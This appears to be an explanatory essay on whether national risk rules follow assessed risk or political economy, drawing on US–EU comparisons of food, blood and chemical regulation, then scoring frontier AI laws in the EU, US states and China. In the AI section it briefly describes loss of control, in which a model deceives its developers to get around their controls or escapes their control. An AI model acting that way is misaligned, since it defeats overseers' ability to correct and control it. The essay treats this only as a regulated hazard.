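# Do National AI Rules Follow Assessed Risk or Political Economy?

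## What it means for a rule to track risk

Governments often disagree about how strictly to regulate things that can hurt people, such as pesticides, beef and donated blood. One of the newest cases is frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some of these models are good at finding flaws in software, and an attacker could use one to break into the computers of a bank or a hospital. The European Union and the US federal government both have rules that cover this danger, but they are very different kinds of rules.

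In Europe the duties are binding. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to test them (including by deliberate attack), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act defines systemic risk broadly, as large-scale harm to things such as public health, safety and public security, so it includes cyberattacks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission can enforce the duties with fines.

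The American rule is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. It directs security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be covered. Developers of those models may choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

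The EU's duties also bind companies from outside Europe that offer their models there, so an American developer can be subject to both sets of rules for the same model. Do differences like this one follow what governments know about the risks, or do they follow political economy? Political economy here means which firms would pay, what voters fear, which rival states are catching up, and who can take part in the decision under the political system.

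### Risk, concern and precaution

A *hazard* is a possible source of harm, such as a chemical, a disease or an AI capability. An *assessed risk* is officials' or experts' explicit estimate of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Britain's agriculture ministry made an unusually exact estimate in the late 1990s, after mad cow disease had begun to infect people. It put the chance that infected nerve tissue in beef sold on the bone would cause one extra human case nationwide at 5 per cent per year, or about one in a billion for each person. Wiener and Rogers (2002) note in *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe* that lightning posed a greater risk. The government nonetheless banned beef on the bone from 1997 to 1999.

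*Public concern* is how worried people are, and it can differ widely from assessed risk. Flynn describes a comparison in which 15 risk-assessment experts and 40 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. The League members ranked nuclear power first and X-rays 22nd, while the experts ranked them 20th and seventh. Such a gap may come partly from ignorance, but it may also reflect values, since people also care whether a risk is voluntary, familiar or fairly shared.

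*Precaution* means regulating early and strictly while a risk is still uncertain. Acting early may produce a false positive, a burdensome rule against something harmless, while waiting may produce a false negative, harm that an earlier rule would have prevented. In August 1999 the US Food and Drug Administration told blood banks to turn away anyone who had spent more than six months in Britain between 1980 and 1996, in case transfusions could spread mad cow disease. Nobody had documented such a transmission, and the Red Cross expected to lose about 2 per cent of its donors. France declined to exclude donors who had travelled to Britain, citing a shortage of blood. The United States therefore showed greater *relative precaution* on this hazard, meaning that it regulated earlier and more strictly than another jurisdiction (a body that makes binding rules, such as a country, the EU or an American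 state).

*Stringency* is how much a rule forbids or requires as written, whether or not anybody enforces it. It can be hard to compare between rules. *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of ozone in outdoor air. American rules let ozone exceed the legal limit once a year and European rules allow it 26 times, but the European limit is stricter. It is difficult to say which rule demands more without knowing how ozone levels vary over a year. The two AI rules are easier to rank, since one carries fines and the other is optional.

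Finally, *political economy* is how rules are shaped by who gains, who loses and who has power, including firms, voters, officials and rival states. It can strengthen rules as well as weaken them. Wiener and Rogers report that the United States decided to back the phase-out of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, partly because American producers thought they were ahead of foreign competitors in making substitutes. So industry may have influenced even a strict rule.

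### Three meanings of "tracking risk"

Saying that rules track risk can mean that a government has stricter rules for larger risks. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once tested itself on something close to this. In 1986 and 1987, about 75 of its managers and experts ranked 31 environmental problems by the risk that remained under existing controls. *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (Morgenstern 1987) lists the mismatches. Indoor radon, damage to the ozone layer and global warming ranked high on risk but received little effort. Hazardous waste sites and underground storage tanks ranked medium or low but received much more. The agency's priorities were closer to opinion polls than to its own experts' rankings. Its scientific advisers returned to this finding in the EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), and the GAO,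 the US Congress's auditor, later cited it.

Morgenstern, who directed policy analysis at the EPA, did not conclude that the priorities were simply wrong. Industrial water pollution looked like a small risk partly because the agency had spent years controlling it, and the risk might return if the agency stopped. The rankings also left out the cost of control. An agency with a fixed budget should spend where each dollar removes the most risk, which need not be where the risk is largest. "Effort" in this exercise meant an agency's attention and resources, which are only a rough measure of how strict its rules are.

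Tracking risk can also mean that rules change when assessments change. American import controls on beef and cattle did so for a while. In 1989 the Department of Agriculture barred cattle and certain cattle products from Britain, where the mad cow epidemic was. In 1991 it extended restrictions to every country with confirmed cases. In December 1997, after the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg had reported their first cases in native cattle, it extended them to all of Europe. The EU's AI law provides for this kind of change by requiring the Commission to adjust the law's computing threshold when the technology makes that necessary. A government can update its rules in this way and still have its priorities badly out of order, because a rule that began far too lax may still be too lax after it is tightened.

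When several governments are compared, tracking risk also means that countries with similar assessments have similar rules. AI looks like a good test case because governments can draw on a common body of evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) presents a review of the science by more than 100 experts, and 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel. But a nomination does not commit a government to the findings, and the findings leave a lot open. According to the report, as quoted in Computer Weekly, evidence is lacking on "how to measure the severity, prevalence, and timeframe of emerging risks". Two governments can accept the whole report and still estimate the danger very differently.

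Similar rules are weak evidence of how countries assess a risk, because legislatures copy one another's laws and may do so whatever their own view of the risk. Different rules are weak evidence too, as the American policy on blood shows. British and American officials could have agreed exactly on the chance of infection and still reached opposite decisions, because Britain would have had to turn away its own citizens as donors to match that policy.

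### Where honest weighing and industry interest overlap

The rule placed a much greater burden on Britain because Britain needed British blood, and officials could see this without being lobbied. A government that weighs a rule's drawbacks against its benefits should take that burden into account. It should do the same when the burden falls on an industry.

Suppose a safety rule for frontier AI would prevent $10 billion of harm a year in each of two countries. Its annual *compliance cost*, meaning what following the rule costs a country's firms and users, including lost business, is $12 billion in the country where the developers are based and $3 billion in a country that mostly buys AI from abroad. The buying country adopts the rule and the producing country rejects it. Both governments have the same assessment of the danger, and neither was influenced by lobbying. Both also counted every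 citizen's dollar equally, which means including the losses of AI firms' owners and employees. To an outsider, however, the producing country's government looks as if it is controlled by its technology companies.

If better evidence raises the harm prevented to 20 billion dollars in each country, both should adopt the rule under equal weighing. If the producing country still refuses, and its officials accept the new figure, they are treating a dollar lost through compliance as worth more than 1.6 dollars of harm to everyone else. Honest weighing cannot explain this form of political economy, in which a group's influence on the rule exceeds its share of the national gains and losses. A lenient rule in a country with a large industry is much weaker evidence of such influence, because honest weighing can also lead to one.

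Nobody has figures like these for AI. For some older hazards economists have had official estimates to work with, and there they could separate the two influences at least partly. Cropper, Evans and colleagues (1992), in *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation*, studied 245 decisions that the EPA took between 1975 and 1989 on whether farmers could go on using a cancer-causing pesticide on a particular crop. The agency banned 96 of these uses. The model gives the probability of a ban on pesticide *i* for crop *j* as

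$$P(\text{ban}_{ij}) = P(\alpha_1 R_{ij} + \alpha_2 B_{ij} + \alpha_3 X_{ij} + u_{ij} \geq 0)$$

where *R* stands for the risks to health and the environment, *B* for the benefits of use, *X* for the interventions of interest groups and *u* for whatever the data leave out. The α terms are the weights on each. If officials only balanced risks against benefits, the weight on *X* would be zero. If they only obeyed pressure, the weights on *R* and *B* would be zero.

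None of the weights was zero. Higher risks made a ban more likely and higher benefits made it less likely, as the law required. Comments from growers' organisations also made a ban less likely, and comments from environmental groups made it more likely. Because *B* already includes what a ban would cost producers and consumers, the growers' comments had an effect beyond that of their losses. The agency therefore responded partly to assessed risk and partly to political economy, often in the same decision.

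In Cropper and colleagues' account of the model, an interest group may change the weight that officials give to risks and benefits, or it may tell them about risks and benefits they had missed. A farmer who writes to officials that the substitute pesticide does not work is both lobbying and supplying a fact. Influence counts clearly against honest weighing only when it brings no new facts. One way to look for such influence is to compare groups by how concentrated their losses are. A fall of 0.1 per cent in corn revenues is a far bigger national loss than the loss of half the mango crop, but mango growers are few and each would lose a great deal, so each has more reason to lobby. If officials conceded more to mango growers than to corn growers per dollar at stake, the size of the losses could not be the reason.

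Scholars of regulation call the extreme case *capture*. Engstrom (2013) gives the standard definition, a process that directs policy away from the public interest and towards the interests of a regulated industry, but notes that applying it requires first saying what the public interest is and what policy would have been without the industry's pressure. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, in the New Rambler Review, therefore concludes that showing firms got their way is far from enough to establish capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, likewise stress how hard it is to show that capture exists and how far it goes. The conclusion to a book on preventing capture, published by the Tobin Project, treats capture as a matter of degree and rejects simple correlations between special interests and outcomes as proof.

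The law firm Pillsbury notes that officials reportedly edited the American order on frontier AI to respond to industry concerns. This is evidence that companies had access and probably influence. It would be evidence of capture only if the edits made the order worse for the country as a whole, and companies may have been right about what the earlier draft would cost. The order's stated purpose is to avoid stifling innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". One would expect that equally from a government that had weighed the interests of a large national industry fairly and from one that had weighed them too heavily.

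### Telling the explanations apart

Wiener and Rogers consider five possible reasons why Europe and the United States regulate the same hazards differently, which fall into three groups. Governments may fit rules to local risks and costs, as Britain did with blood. They may use rules to help domestic industries and compete with rival states, as the United States partly did with CFCs. Or rules may follow public fear, which elections, courts and liability law turn into regulation more readily in some countries than in others.

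A single case will usually fit all three, so the evidence has to come from comparisons. One approach is to compare rules across many hazards. If Europeans were simply more cautious than Americans, European rules should be stricter on most hazards. A few famous examples cannot test this, because people tend to remember the examples that fit. Hammitt and colleagues therefore drew their hazards at random from a long list. They gave each hazard equal weight, whatever its size, so their scores can show a general national leaning but not whether larger risks get stricter rules.

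Comparing countries holds the hazard fixed while other factors vary. It is useful to compare countries that assess a danger alike but differ in the size of their industry, or that have similar industries but different public opinion. For AI, countries with different public opinion may be hard to find. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey study across several countries, found broadly similar preferences in nearly all of them, with strong support for regulation and a preference for safety over innovation. If that is right, differences in public opinion alone cannot explain much of the gap between the European and American rules, though differences in how institutions respond to opinion still could.

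Change over time offers the clearest test, because evidence can change within a few months, while a country's institutions and mix of industries seldom change much in that time. A *common shock* is new evidence of danger that reaches several governments at about the same time. Governments that fit rules to risk should respond to it, though not identically, since their costs differ. If rules loosen after a lobbying campaign while the assessments of risk and cost stay the same, industry influence becomes the more likely reason. This test depends on knowing the order of events, which is unclear for many older hazards. Hammitt and colleagues did not try to establish when awareness of each risk began, so a rule that came one year after the first warning can look the same in their data as one that came twenty years after it.

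## What comparisons of European and American risk rules found

In 1999 Pascal Lamy, the EU's trade commissioner, described a difference that many Europeans and Americans took for granted. In his view, Americans would allow any product that nobody had proved risky, while Europeans would refuse to authorise one that might be.

The political scientist David Vogel is the best-known defender of a more careful version of this idea. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), a Regulatory Review article that summarises a book of the same title, he argues that American rules on health, safety and the environment were usually stricter than European ones from 1960 to 1990, and that European rules have usually been stricter since. The stricter American rules covered car exhaust, pesticides, new drugs and chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The stricter European rules include bans on hormones in beef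 and milk production, limits on genetically modified crops, climate change rules, and REACH, the EU's main chemical safety law. Vogel attributes the change to public pressure, politicians' preferences and the legal criteria for making rules.

A general shift like this would be hard to explain by assessed risk, because evidence about beef, chemicals and car exhaust is unlikely to become more worrying in Europe and less worrying in America at about the same time. If European rules became stricter than American ones on most hazards around 1990, the cause was probably something that affects all hazards at once, such as a change in politics or institutions. If the stricter side varies from hazard to hazard, the explanation has to involve something about each hazard, such as local risks, costs or industries.

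### Choosing and scoring 100 hazards

Vogel had made the same claim in earlier papers, and Hammitt and colleagues wanted to test it on hazards that had not been chosen for being famous. They could not find a complete list of hazards, so they built one. They looked for every study of risk perception and every risk-ranking exercise published in Europe or the United States since 1970, starting with a few well-known lists, including the EPA's ranking of environmental problems, and following the references to others.

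This gave them 403 lists with 11,992 entries. They removed entries about other parts of the world, and a few that were too vague or that no government could regulate, such as a friend who does not appreciate a gift. Many of the remaining 10,869 entries described the same hazards in different words, like "policework" and "being a policeman". Merging these left 2,878 distinct hazards, which the study calls risks. The work took a postdoctoral researcher and six part-time assistants about a year.

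Starting from hazards that governments already regulate would have been easier, but it would have missed hazards that one side had not yet regulated, where a difference in precaution is most likely to show. The list they built is also skewed, because most of it comes from English-language academic research on risk perception, and far more entries concern the United States than Europe. It represents the hazards that researchers thought worth asking people about, which may differ a lot from the hazards that do the most harm.

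The sample was 100 hazards drawn at random from the 2,878. Fabry and Garbasso (2014), in *The Reality of Precaution*, name most of the 100. They include air pollution, highway safety and genetic engineering, but also snowboarding, roller coasters, jewellery and sake.

Two of the researchers, Denise Kall and Zheng Zhou, then judged which side had the stricter rules on each hazard in each year from 1970 to 2004. They scored each hazard +1 for a year when European rules were stricter, −1 when American rules were stricter, and 0 when the rules were equal or they could not tell. They counted both federal and state rules in the United States, and both EU law and the rules of the strictest Western European country they could find. Because the scores compare the strictest rules found on each side, a typical European country might have had looser rules than the scores suggest.

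The yearly scores also show which side acted first. Suppose the United States regulated a hazard in 1975 and Europe adopted an equally strict rule in 1985. The hazard would score 0 through 1974, −1 each year from 1975 through 1984, and 0 from 1985 on. Its average over the 35 years would be −10/35, or about −0.29.

Some judgments were much firmer than others, because old European rules were hard to find. The researchers therefore gave each score a confidence weight from 0 (no confidence) to 3 (very high confidence). If *s* is the score for hazard *i* in year *t* and *c* is the confidence weight, the weighted score is

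$$w_{it} = \frac{c_{it}}{3} \times s_{it}$$

A score of −1 with a confidence of 1 therefore becomes −0.33. Hammitt and colleagues prefer the weighted scores because weighting reduces the effect of an American lead that might only reflect a missing European document.

### A small shift and many exceptions

Over all hazards and years, the average score was 0.04 when weighted, very slightly toward Europe, and −0.02 when unweighted, very slightly toward the United States. Neither is statistically significantly different from zero. When Hammitt and colleagues sorted the hazards into types, European rules were slightly stricter on average for ten types and American rules for five. The few differences that looked statistically significant were all toward stricter American rules, for recreation; alcohol, tobacco and other drugs; and, in the unweighted scores only, pollution.

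The average changed little until about 1990 and then moved slowly toward Europe. Between the first five years (1970–1974) and the last five (2000–2004) it rose by 0.06 in the weighted scores and 0.12 in the unweighted ones. These numbers are easier to grasp as hazards switching sides. A hazard that goes from clearly stricter in America (−1) to clearly stricter in Europe (+1) gains 2 points. If three hazards out of 100 do this and the other 97 stay where they are, the average rises by

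$$\frac{3 \times 2 + 97 \times 0}{100} = 0.06$$

The weighted shift is equivalent to 3 per cent of hazards switching sides, and the unweighted shift to 6 per cent.

In fact many more hazards moved, but in both directions, so that most of the movement cancelled out. Hammitt and colleagues sorted the hazards by their unweighted scores into these patterns:

| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of hazards |
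|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Moved toward Europe | 21 |
| Moved toward the United States | 14 |
| Back and forth, or otherwise complex | 12 |

Of the 21 hazards that moved toward Europe, nine went from equal to a European lead, seven went from an American lead to equal, and five went from an American lead to a European one. Of the 14 that moved toward the United States, eleven went from equal to an American lead, two went from a European lead to equal, and one went from a European lead to an American one.

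We can calculate from these numbers that, leaving out the 12 complex cases, American rules were stricter on 21 hazards at the start of the period and European rules on 14. At the end, European rules were stricter on 25 and American rules still on 21. By this count Europe did overtake the United States, as Vogel says, but its final lead was only four hazards out of 88. The American total stayed the same because the United States lost its lead on some hazards and gained one on as many others.

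The shift was larger for hazards that affect nature. Their average weighted score rose by 0.19, compared with 0.07 for hazards to health and 0.05 for hazards to safety, though many hazards belong to more than one of these groups. Vogel's claim therefore fits environmental rules better than rules in general.

The appearance of parity comes partly from missing information. For 12 of the hazards, the researchers found no information about rules on either side and scored them as equal in every year. They also scored hazards as equal by default when a hazard was too broad to compare, or when one side used a tax and the other a ban. Without those 12, the "equally strict" group still has 21 hazards and remains the largest of the study's ten detailed patterns.

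Missing information may also have produced some of the shift. The team worked in the United States and could find old American rules more easily than old European ones, which would make America look stricter in the 1970s than it was. This may be why the shift is only half as large in the weighted scores. Between 1989 and 2004, the change in the weighted scores was not statistically significant, and the change in the unweighted scores was significant only under a lenient test. The researchers call the evidence for a trend suggestive.

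The two scorers also disagreed by an average of 0.10 points before they settled their differences, which is more than the whole weighted shift. When one scorer believed that European rules existed but could not find them, that scorer recorded a tie, while the other recorded an American lead. These disagreements make it hard to say which side was stricter overall. They affect the trend less, because both scorers' results show little change before 1990 and a slow shift toward relatively stricter European rules afterwards.

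The researchers compared rules as written, dating each by its enactment, and did not check whether anybody obeyed them. If one side tends to write strict rules and enforce them weakly, its scores will make it look stricter than it is in practice. There is some reason to suspect this of Europe. Wiener and Rogers argue that American courts and citizens' groups are more likely to force the government to carry out strict legal language. *Transatlantic patterns of risk regulation* (2017), a report from the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC) in Lausanne, found that the United States enforced its limits on car exhaust more vigorously than Europe did.

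### Vogel and the question of which hazards matter

In 2011 Wiener, Rogers, Hammitt and Peter Sand published *The Reality of Precaution*, a book that combined the 100-hazard study with about a dozen detailed case studies. In the case studies, Europe had become more precautionary about genetically modified food, toxic chemicals and climate change, while the United States had become more precautionary about tobacco, fine particles in the air, mad cow disease and terrorism. Vogel's book appeared the following year, and in 2013 the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* published reviews of both books, with replies.

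The two books agree on all the individual cases they share except mad cow disease. Both find that Europe has been stricter than the United States since 1990 on beef hormones, genetically modified food, chemicals and climate change, and that the two have converged in how they approve new drugs. Their main disagreement is over whether Vogel's cases are representative of risk rules in general.

Vogel replied that his book was meant to cover only the risks to health, safety and the environment that were "caused by business" and were important, as measured by cost, political attention or the harm at stake. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, object that this limit is arbitrary and hard to apply. For example, Vogel left out the risk of catching mad cow disease from donated blood because, he said, business did not cause it. But farms, feed makers,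 hospitals and blood banks all contribute to that risk, and American rules on it were stricter than European ones.

Their stronger objection is that, even if the limit makes sense, Vogel did not draw cases at random from within it, so nobody can tell how typical they are. Wiener and colleagues judged that business caused at least 80 of the 100 hazards in their own sample, directly or indirectly. Only five of these, about 6 per cent, had switched completely from an American to a European lead.

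That figure slightly understates the support for Vogel's argument. The book does describe some complete reversals, but its main claim is that European rules are now more likely to be the stricter ones. Nine hazards in the sample went from equally strict rules to stricter European ones, which also supports this claim. Counting such shifts helps Vogel's case less than one might expect, though, because eleven other hazards went from equal strictness to an American lead.

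The question of importance is harder to settle. Every hazard in the sample counts the same, which produces some odd results. Roller coasters, amusement park rides and theme parks are separate entries, each with a weighted score of −0.26. Their combined score of −0.78 pulls the average toward the United States more than smoking rules do, at −0.51. Vogel and one of the reviewers, Adam Burgess, suspected that the shift toward Europe would look bigger if important hazards counted for more.

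Wiener and colleagues answer that neither of them offers evidence for this. Tobacco and fine particles are arguably the deadliest hazards in either book, and the United States has been more precautionary than Europe on both since 1990, though Europe has been more precautionary on climate change. They add that, for the claim to hold, the 5 or 6 per cent of hazards on which relative precaution shifted toward Europe would have to be many times more important than all the others, which they consider highly implausible.

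This last argument seems to be mistaken. The 5 or 6 per cent is what is left after movements in opposite directions cancel out, and 21 per cent of the hazards actually moved toward Europe. These 21 gained 26 points between them (nine and seven hazards gained 1 point each, and five gained 2). The 14 that moved toward the United States lost 15 points. With equal weights the average therefore rises by 11/100, or 0.11. Now suppose that each of the 21 hazards is three times as important as any other hazard. The average then rises by

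$$\frac{3 \times 26 - 15}{3 \times 21 + 79} = \frac{63}{142} \approx 0.44$$

which is as large a shift as if 22 per cent of hazards, measured by importance, had switched sides. If instead the 14 hazards that moved toward the United States are the ones that are three times as important, the average falls by about 0.15. So fairly modest differences in importance could turn the result into a large shift toward Europe or reverse it. Vogel may be right about the hazards that matter most, but showing this would take a list of hazards with an estimate of the harm each one does, and neither side has produced one.

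The study also stops in 2004, before some of Vogel's best examples. REACH and the EU's ban on using antibiotics to make farm animals grow faster both date from 2006, and Europe banned the chemical BPA in baby bottles after that. The scores cannot show whether these later rules were part of a broader movement or were balanced by stricter American rules on other hazards.

No published version of the scores seems to run past 2004. In 2013 Wiener and colleagues said they were studying a smaller sample of 30 hazards in more depth, mainly to test explanations. IRGC's 2017 report updated the case studies for food, cars, chemicals and medicines, and again found each side stricter on some hazards. For example, American rules were stricter on trans fats and unpasteurised dairy products, and European rules were stricter on antibiotics in farming. But IRGC chose these sectors because they mattered for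 trade, and says they are not a representative sample. It still relied on the older scores for its overall picture, although it describes them as running to the present.

### Mad cow disease and beef hormones

Whether Europe or the United States is stricter can vary even between hazards in the same food. Wiener and Rogers compared how the two dealt with two hazards in beef, often through the same agencies.

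Britain found its first case of mad cow disease in 1985, and scientists soon suspected cattle feed containing protein from the remains of cattle and sheep. The United States stopped importing British cattle and certain cattle products in July 1989, although it had found no cases at home. France, West Germany and Italy banned British beef in the first half of 1990, but agreed to lift their bans in June, when the EU tightened its own rules. British beef remained on sale in much of Europe while the epidemic grew to its peak of about 1,000 new cattle cases a week in January 1993.

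On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that a new form of a fatal brain disease had appeared in young people, who might have caught it from beef. One week later the European Commission banned all exports of British beef and cattle. The United States had imposed its own ban more than six years earlier. The EU started to relax its ban within three months and ended it in August 1999, but France refused to reopen its market and lost a court case over the refusal in 2001. Meanwhile, the United States had extended its ban to all of Europe.

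In 2001 American regulators proposed going further still on blood, by tightening their limit on donors' time in Britain from six months to three and turning away anyone who had spent five years anywhere in Europe. The proposal was expected to reduce the American blood supply by 5 to 8 per cent. New York would also have lost the quarter of its blood that it imported from Europe. European officials considered the risk theoretical, or at most very small.

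Europe was stricter on other parts of the same problem. Britain banned the suspect protein in cattle feed in 1988 and the EU did so in 1994, while the United States had only a voluntary ban until 1997. According to IRGC, the EU also tested cattle at slaughter as a general policy, while the United States tested those that showed signs of illness. Giving mad cow disease a single score requires deciding whether imports and blood matter more than feed and testing. Kall and Zhou had to make this kind of judgment for many of their hazards.

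The roles were reversed with the hormones that American farmers use to make cattle grow faster. Europeans became alarmed in the 1970s, when an illegal hormone in veal seemed to have caused abnormal development in adolescents. The EU's Council of Ministers first restricted growth hormones in 1981 and sponsored a scientific inquiry into five of them. The inquiry found no health risk from three and had no data on the other two, and later studies found no significant risk from those either. The Council banned all five anyway in 1985. The EU's agriculture commissioner, Frans Andriessen, explained that "scientific advice is important, but it is not decisive", because public opinion made the issue political.

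The United States took the case to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 1997 that the ban broke trade rules because the EU had not based it on an assessment of the risk. The EU lost its appeal in 1998 but kept the ban, and in 2009 the two sides agreed that Europe would let in more American beef raised without the hormones. Europe did have a scientific argument, since the hormones cause cancer in animals at high doses and it is hard to tell from this what low doses do to people. But some of them occur naturally in the human body, arguably in larger amounts than treated meat provides.

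A general difference in caution between Europeans and Americans cannot explain both cases, and assessed risk does not explain them well either. The EU banned hormones against the findings of its own inquiry, and the United States restricted blood donors on a conjecture. The American rule looks better in hindsight, because the disease was real (Britain had 177 human cases by 2015) and early results from experiments on sheep suggested that blood might carry it. But regulators did not know this when they acted. They feared transmission through blood and had very little evidence about how likely it was.

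### Five explanations

Wiener and Rogers thought that each of their five explanations ran into trouble.

Wiener and Rogers found little sign that any of the governments had carefully compared the danger of infected blood with the danger of running short of blood. One would expect to see that analysis if each government had weighed the merits and reached a different answer because its circumstances were different, although Britain's need for its own blood donors suggests that explanation.

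Differences in political systems are another possible explanation. Proportional voting has given Green parties seats in European parliaments and sometimes a place in government, while the American system shuts small parties out. This might explain why Europe would be stricter in general, or become so over time, but it cannot explain why Europe was stricter on hormones and laxer on blood in the same decade. The United States also passed demanding laws on air pollution and oil spills in 1990, about when its rules were supposedly becoming less strict than Europe's.

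Public perceptions of risk are a more promising explanation because they vary more from one hazard to another. People tend to fear what seems unnatural or what resembles a recent scandal. Memories of blood infected with HIV may have made American regulators nervous about donors who had eaten British beef. But France had a worse HIV blood scandal, in which officials were convicted of crimes, and it still declined to turn away donors who had been to Britain.

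Governments may also have been protecting domestic industries. This fits the EU's ban on a hormone that makes cows give more milk. The EU's own veterinary committee had found that the hormone posed no danger to people, but EU officials feared it would drive small dairy farms out of business. Protecting domestic industry also fits the American ban on British beef, which competed with American beef. However, trade rivalry has little to do with rules on blood donors, guns or speed limits, where Europe and the United States also differ.

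The last explanation is differences in legal systems. It is generally easier to sue a company for damages in the United States, so Americans may have less need to prevent harm through regulation. Blood banks are an exception because almost every state protects them from such lawsuits, which could explain why American regulators were so strict about blood. The threat of lawsuits against governments is a weaker explanation. Some European governments can be sued for failing to regulate, which might make their officials more cautious. But the American agency that restricted blood donors was the most cautious of all, even though it probably could not have been sued.

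Wiener and Rogers conclude that none of the five explanations accounts for the whole pattern, though a combination of several may help. They also allow that the pattern could be partly random, if rules depend on which scandal is in the news.

This verdict is weaker than it sounds, because they compared each explanation with a handful of cases and counted it as insufficient if some did not fit. Almost any real influence would fail this test, since other influences will sometimes outweigh it. For instance, no single factor would have explained every pesticide decision that Cropper and colleagues studied. Measuring how much each factor matters requires many cases and a number for each factor in each case. Hammitt and colleagues hoped that other researchers would use their scores for this purpose.

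The scores include no estimate of how dangerous each hazard was in Europe or the United States, so they cannot show whether the stricter side faced the greater danger. They do cast doubt on the simple prediction that Europe will regulate every AI hazard more strictly because Europeans are more cautious. Over 35 years, that assumption would have been wrong about most of the hazards in the sample, so it makes more sense to score AI rules one hazard at a time too.

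## How AI rules in the EU, the United States and China compare, hazard by hazard

Most AI-specific laws are less than five years old, so there are far fewer to compare than there were rules on food or pesticides. The comparison can still use the same test of who acted earlier and whose written rules are stricter now.

The nine hazards compared here range from AI models that could help someone build a biological weapon to unlabeled AI-generated videos. Each was included because at least one government has regulated it, so the list omits hazards that nobody has regulated, on which the EU, the United States and China would tie. The scores are this reference's own illustration, and readers who disagree with one can change it and recount.

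As in Hammitt and colleagues' study of 100 hazards, a US state's rule counts as American if the state acted earlier or more strictly than the federal government. For Europe, their study also counted the strictest Western European country, but the scores here use only EU law. This may make Europe look slightly laxer than it would under their method.

### The most capable models

The EU's duties for the most capable models date from June 2024. Three American states have since passed laws on the same subject. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the three state laws share a core template.

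| Law | Adopted or signed | Applies from | Computing used in training | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | Above 10^25 operations (presumption) | "Without undue delay" |
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Above 10^26 operations | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Above 10^26 operations | 72 hours |
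| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | Above 10^26 operations | 72 hours |

The state laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. The main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

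The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The plan must explain how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger and how it uses outside evaluators. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. However, the developer chooses its own thresholds, so it could comply by following an undemanding plan. According to the law's opening findings, the major developers were already publishing such plans voluntarily. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

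New York adds something close to registration. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file that names its main owners and the people officials can contact. The developer must also pay a share of the scheme's running costs.

The Illinois law is the first to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The state Senate's version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives auditors access to unredacted documents and bars the developer from tying their pay to the result. The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which mostly means following its own plan, so a developer could pass with a model that many experts would consider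 unsafe.

The EU's rule on catastrophic misuse is stricter than California's or New York's because it requires providers to reduce the risks, whether or not their own plans call for it. The EU's maximum fines are also much larger, at 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that California's limit is 1 million dollars per violation. New York's is 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones. For a developer with 10 billion dollars in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is 300 million dollars.

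The comparison is closer on loss of control, where a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. The state laws name this hazard directly. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used only inside the company, where a loss of control could happen before anyone outside knows the model exists.

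The EU's law is less clear about models that are still inside the company. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, but the Act also generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current Act. The EU's code of practice for these models lists loss of control as a risk to assess, but signing the code is voluntary. The EU therefore has the stronger duty to reduce risk, while the states more clearly cover models that are still inside the company. It is hard to say which matters more, so the score is a tie.

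China's main AI rules do not single out catastrophic risk from frontier models. In July 2023, seven government departments issued interim measures on generative AI, which require public services that can influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file with the government. These checks largely concern content. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* describes two later additions. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for ethical guidelines and stronger risk assessment. A trial guideline of April 2026 requires experts to review high-risk systems, including those that make autonomous decisions in safety-critical settings. These rules could apply to a dangerous frontier model, but they are less specific than the European and American ones.

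### Hiring and biometric surveillance

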